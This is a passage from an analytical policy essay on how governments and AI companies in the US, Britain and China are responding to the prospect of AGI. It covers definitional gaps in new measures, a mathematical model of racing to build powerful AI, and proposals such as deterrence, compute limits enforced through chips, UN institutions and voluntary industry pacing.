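- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and how to defend against it
- examine how commanders could keep control of AI and override it.

Section 1535 does not define AGI. According to ModernAction, a very similar Senate bill, S.2604, defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across *most* cognitive tasks. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used IBM's definition, which requires this for *any* task. The omission does little harm in a planning committee because no right or penalty depends on the definition. But unless the committee supplies its own definition, any date it forecasts for AGI may not be comparable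 with other forecasts.

The committee does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part must be public. Its mandate ends on 31 December 2027, eight months before the median date of even the fast Metaculus forecast. Other sections of the act last longer or cover narrower tasks. Section 1533 creates a team to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems by 2028, and section 6601 calls for National Security Agency guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage, Lawfare reports.

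The White House has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord with four layers of control: safeguards during training and use, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a review by each company's board. The accord has no apparent legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

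Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads with three other officials. It is supposed to coordinate federal policy and deal with companies, consumers and religious groups. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found no statement of its powers and no role for it in enforcing the accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Congress could therefore receive the defence committee's report, which would leave AGI undefined, within days of seeing the Force's, which would use "super intelligence" to mean any AI.

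### Britain

Britain's measures mostly concern serious incidents. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the government would extend two pilot projects that had helped find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in its computer systems. The government is also working with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond when AI agents cause an incident, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). It will also examine how organisations could report near misses.

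Most of this was still a promise to consider action. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that there was no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims of incidents, and not to AI companies.

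The government went further after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, and a review of every department's cyber defences. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also promises to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The latest budget provided £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. The total is about £10 per resident, which is modest for measures that are mostly useful whichever forecast proves right. Burnham also wants an international agreement, the Manchester Compact.

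Britain doesn't fully control AISI's testing, because developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan announced in October that AISI was again testing the latest models. Spending more on staff would not protect Britain from another request like this.

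LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that Narayan spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of superintelligence". But none of the British measures depends on where that threshold lies.

| Measure | Term | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| US defence committee | Artificial general intelligence | None |
| White House accord | Super intelligence | None known |
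| Super Intelligence Force | Super intelligence | The existing federal definition of AI, for now |
| Britain's October measures | Serious incidents involving AI agents | None known; no human-level test |
| Britain's AI Cabinet Committee | AI that improves itself | AI that improves itself without human direction; no test |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds human performance across most domains, or meets a separate test of danger |

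### What the new Congress could do

The Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 make a federal law more likely, but Trump opposes binding rules. If every Democrat voted to override his veto, they would still need 11 Republican senators to reach the required 67 votes, and dozens of Republican representatives to reach 290 in the House. Wiblin describes four ways to make progress without that many votes on a strong standalone bill:

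- Pass measures that both parties already like. He thinks stronger security for model weights could win 70 votes or more in the Senate, and sees some signs of similar support for whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports.
- Add provisions to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill. Section 1535 became law that way. He suggests money for the federal body that tests AI models.
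- Question nominees for senior government posts, and delay or reject those whose views on AI differ sharply from the Senate's.
- Hold hearings at which company staff answer under oath, for example about which models they are training and which safety results they have not published.

These routes fit the sorting above fairly well, since the measures with the best prospects are mostly useful even without AGI. Hearings would also reduce the ignorance that makes early rules risky. State politicians such as Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois want more. He has asked the new Congress for federal requirements on risk assessment, testing and monitoring that would not override state laws, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. In the same report, Volodymyr Kindratenko, a professor at the University of Illinois, warns that the technology moves fast enough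 that a rule written today may not be relevant tomorrow.

Wiblin expects that a much larger shift will require another shock, such as an AI attack that disables critical infrastructure. Legislators might then be far more willing to act, but also angrier and less well informed, so he wants people to draft good laws now. Drafting takes few resources, and Congress could pass a finished bill within weeks of a disaster. It would be much harder to recruit testers, secure data centres or build a payment system in that time.

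## Would states and companies hold back as AGI comes near?

A government can write emergency plans on its own, but if it alone slows its AI companies, it may hand their lead to a rival. On 20 November President Trump said of super intelligence (SI), his government's term for AI, that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he is right, coming second is worth little, and a leader delayed a month by a safety test could lose everything. People who believe this have a reason to race even if AGI has no sharp threshold, because they expect a finish line and fear that delay would let a rival reach it first.

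### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

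A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1 the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level. The result depends on what the teams know (s can never exceed 1):

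- If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses s = µ ÷ (e × n).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x ÷ (e × n − e + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins with s = its lead over the runner-up ÷ e.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, both know it, and e = 1. If the leader takes full precautions, its score is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4. The other team can beat that by cutting its own precautions to just under 0.6, and it prefers an almost 60 per cent chance of winning without a disaster to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to cut its precautions to 0.4, which raises its score to 1.0. The other team could match that only by giving up all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader still wins, but with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If e were 0.5, the leader could stop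 at 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, and the risk would be 20 per cent.

The table gives the average risk of disaster over all the capabilities that chance could produce when µ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, as the top row shows. If a team starting from full safety cuts its precautions by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point, but a disaster becomes one point more likely if it wins. With two teams, each would have won half the time anyway, so the cut adds half a point to the team's overall risk of causing a disaster. This cancels the gain, so neither team benefits from cutting. With five teams, each would have won a fifth of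 the time, so the added risk is only a fifth of a point, and they keep cutting until s falls to 0.4.

An exception occurs when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With µ at 10 and e at 1, the risk is 1.3 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five.

A less intuitive finding is that teams have a stronger reason to cut corners when they know the race is close than when they know nothing about where they stand. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement. It would therefore help most if rivals could see each other's precautions without seeing each other's progress. In practice the two are hard to separate. Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads help outsiders watch for an acceleration,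 but OpenAI can also use them to judge how close the race is.

Nobody can measure µ or e for the AI industry, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that each team chooses its precautions once and that more safety always means less speed. Its main use is to show which changes would make a race less dangerous.

### If there is no finish line

If AGI arrived gradually, the prize would probably be shared, because a company a few months behind could still sell its products. OpenAI and Anthropic both already earn large revenues. In the model, a shared prize has the same effect as lower enmity (e). Lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk for two fully informed teams from 42 to 23 per cent.

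Gradual progress also lets companies learn from small accidents and strengthen their precautions before building the next AI system. The formal model rules this out because each company chooses only once. But gradual progress doesn't make racing safe. If a company took ten steps, each with an independent 5 per cent risk of disaster, the total risk would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). And if AI research began to accelerate itself, a lead of a few months could grow until the leader took the whole prize.

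### Proposals for restraint

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that rival states won't trust each other. They describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, with strikes on data centres. States would expect this response, and so would not make the attempt.

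The trigger is a rival's bid for dominance, and intelligence services would do most of the verification. One advantage is that this doesn't require a treaty. The main objection is that nobody has agreed what such a bid looks like. A large training run could be for a commercial chatbot, while a dangerous acceleration could come from better software on chips a company already owns. A government that guessed wrong might attack a harmless project and start a war, or notice a dangerous one too late.

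The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

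This puts the burden of proof on developers, which makes sense if a mistake could be irreversible. But the statement is only a sentence or two long, and it provides no means of verification and doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus existed. The most serious difficulty is that a ban on developing superintelligence has to apply before anyone has built it, when a developer may not know which training run would produce it.

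Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the same institute, has a more detailed answer. Aguirre (2025), in *Chapter 8*, of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, separates what governments should prohibit, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from the powerful general systems that they should manage. He wants definitions of prohibited development to be as crisp as possible. He would rely heavily on control of computing power, because AI chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. Unlike uranium, they can also contain security features that help to enforce a limit:

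- A chip can work only in approved locations.
- It can refuse to connect to chips that are not on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- It can require a new licence after a set amount of training or use, and stop if none arrives.
- It can limit how fast a model runs.

The run on 10,000 processors reaches 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, in about 29 days. If each licence covered a week, the developer would need five, and a regulator could stop the run at any renewal. If the processors could connect only in groups of 1,000, the same run on one group would take about 290 days.

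The trigger in this scheme is an amount of computation, and the chips themselves would do part of the verification. The scheme's chief weakness is that the limit would have to keep falling as software became more efficient. Chips already in use may also lack the necessary features, and every country that can make advanced chips would have to support the scheme. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China is ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as it builds its own supply, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. Once China has a competitive supply, a limit built into American chips will no longer constrain it.

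In 2025, an expert panel recommended building international institutions in a report for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents. The panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider four measures: a global observatory to give early warning, a system for certifying safe AGI, a framework convention, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency. The panel's reason for starting is the expected approach of AGI, but its proposals don't tie any duty to a particular test result. Certification would provide verification, perhaps joined later by an agency with inspectors.

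A UN convention could give a say to the many countries that have no leading AI company. The main objection is that it would be slow and would bind only the states that joined. The EU took more than five years to make rules for general-purpose models enforceable, even though its members already shared institutions and courts. China and the US, the two leading AI powers, also disagree about the forum. China's foreign ministry said that China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

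### What companies and governments did in 2026

None of these proposals is in force. Companies and governments made smaller promises in 2026, and few of them have legal force.

| Subject | Pledged or proposed | Done by early December | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI development | Anthropic and OpenAI would admit embedded outside evaluators | Both companies delayed some training | None from the pledges |
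| US-China talks on AI risks | Further talks and a channel for reporting incidents | One meeting in September; a second planned for 27 November | No published treaty |
| Military AI | Human involvement, according to Bessent | No written statement | None |
| Manchester Compact | Four safeguards, for agreement in November 2027 | Proposal only | None |
| AI chips for China | Tighter American restrictions | New steps in November | Export controls are enforceable |

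The restrictions on chips are the exception, and their purpose is to slow a competitor.

### Can companies pace themselves?

In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. AI company employees also expressed support in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

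Outside evaluators embedded in companies could help rivals trust each other by confirming that a company was taking its promised precautions, without the company having to publish its research. But evaluators who can see a training run can't necessarily stop it. An agreement on the pace of development would change the incentives more, though it is harder to arrange. Competitors who agree to delay their products may break competition law unless the government allows it, and a company outside the agreement could overtake them.

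Amodei's second essay, in November, turned to legislation. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists Amodei's principles as risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of frontier development. A law could bind a company that refuses to join, at least within one country.

Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown, pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns without one. OpenAI and Anthropic have also delayed work without waiting for competitors to do the same, which gives him some support. A hacking incident or an unreliable model can hurt a developer long before anyone reaches AGI, so companies have a reason for caution that the race model leaves out. But one of OpenAI's pauses lasted only two weeks,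 and Anthropic's postponement is for at least six. These delays are weak evidence that a company would wait a year if it believed a rival was about to win. Anthropic's policy no longer promises a pause when the company lacks a significant lead.

According to VOA, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote in November that researchers would have to leave the "default path" to avoid a "handover" of society to AI.

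Trump said the US would lose its leadership if it held back. He has rejected new guardrails, and the White House accord he signed with six companies is voluntary. The public seems more willing to slow down. Wiblin cites figures showing that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. These figures don't show whether people would accept a slowdown if they thought it would let China take the lead.

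Wiblin wants governments to slow the race while models are "around the human level", so that companies have time to study how their models behave, check the models' work and improve their methods of control. The timing makes sense, since such models could be useful for safety research without being far beyond human understanding. But a system can be well above that level in mathematics and below it in other work, so a law would need a more specific trigger. The Sanders-Casar bill would instead pause development above a compute threshold.

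### Washington and Beijing

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China called it the "AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference in names does little harm, because both statements discuss risks and benefits in general terms and neither sets a threshold.

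Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Testing is a promising subject because better tests can make both countries safer without revealing how capable their models are. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese magazine Caixin, suggests the more demanding topic of what developers must do before they release a system.

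The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but only if officials know what to report and who will respond. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements had not covered who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. The next day Bessent said that the two leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this, and its scope is unclear because he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions".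 The latter could exclude most of what an army does. Outsiders would also find it hard to verify whether a commander had weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

Both governments had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither appears to have published an account of it by early December, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place.

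Meanwhile, the competition continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent argued that American laboratories have to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

The race model partly supports him, since a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions. But restrictions can also increase enmity. Suppose they widened the lead in the two-team example from 0.4 to 0.6 while raising e from 0.5 to 0.75. The leader's safety level would be 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8, the same as before. The lead is also worth less if China can copy American models. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing their weights, in which case faster American progress would speed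 up China's too. Better security would therefore help a cautious leader more than extra speed would.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to bring in more countries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree on the Manchester Compact when its leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK describes four safeguards:

- People stay in control of AI systems and can identify problems and intervene.
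- Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, including through science and medicine.

None of these safeguards depends on a definition of AGI, so governments could adopt them without agreeing on whether it has arrived. The first still needs a test, because almost every developer would say that people control its systems today. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, which could provide that test.

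In a speech to the UN, Burnham cited as a precedent the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles for each country to implement (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*, 2026). That method is faster than negotiating a treaty, but G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and in 2008 governments were responding to losses that had already happened. The Compact would also need the support of an American president who opposes global regulation.

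The summit is also almost a year away. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 89 to 131 days, AI systems could by then complete tasks 7 to 16 times as long as they can now. Companies could adopt the technical standards much sooner, because no government would have to vote or sign anything.
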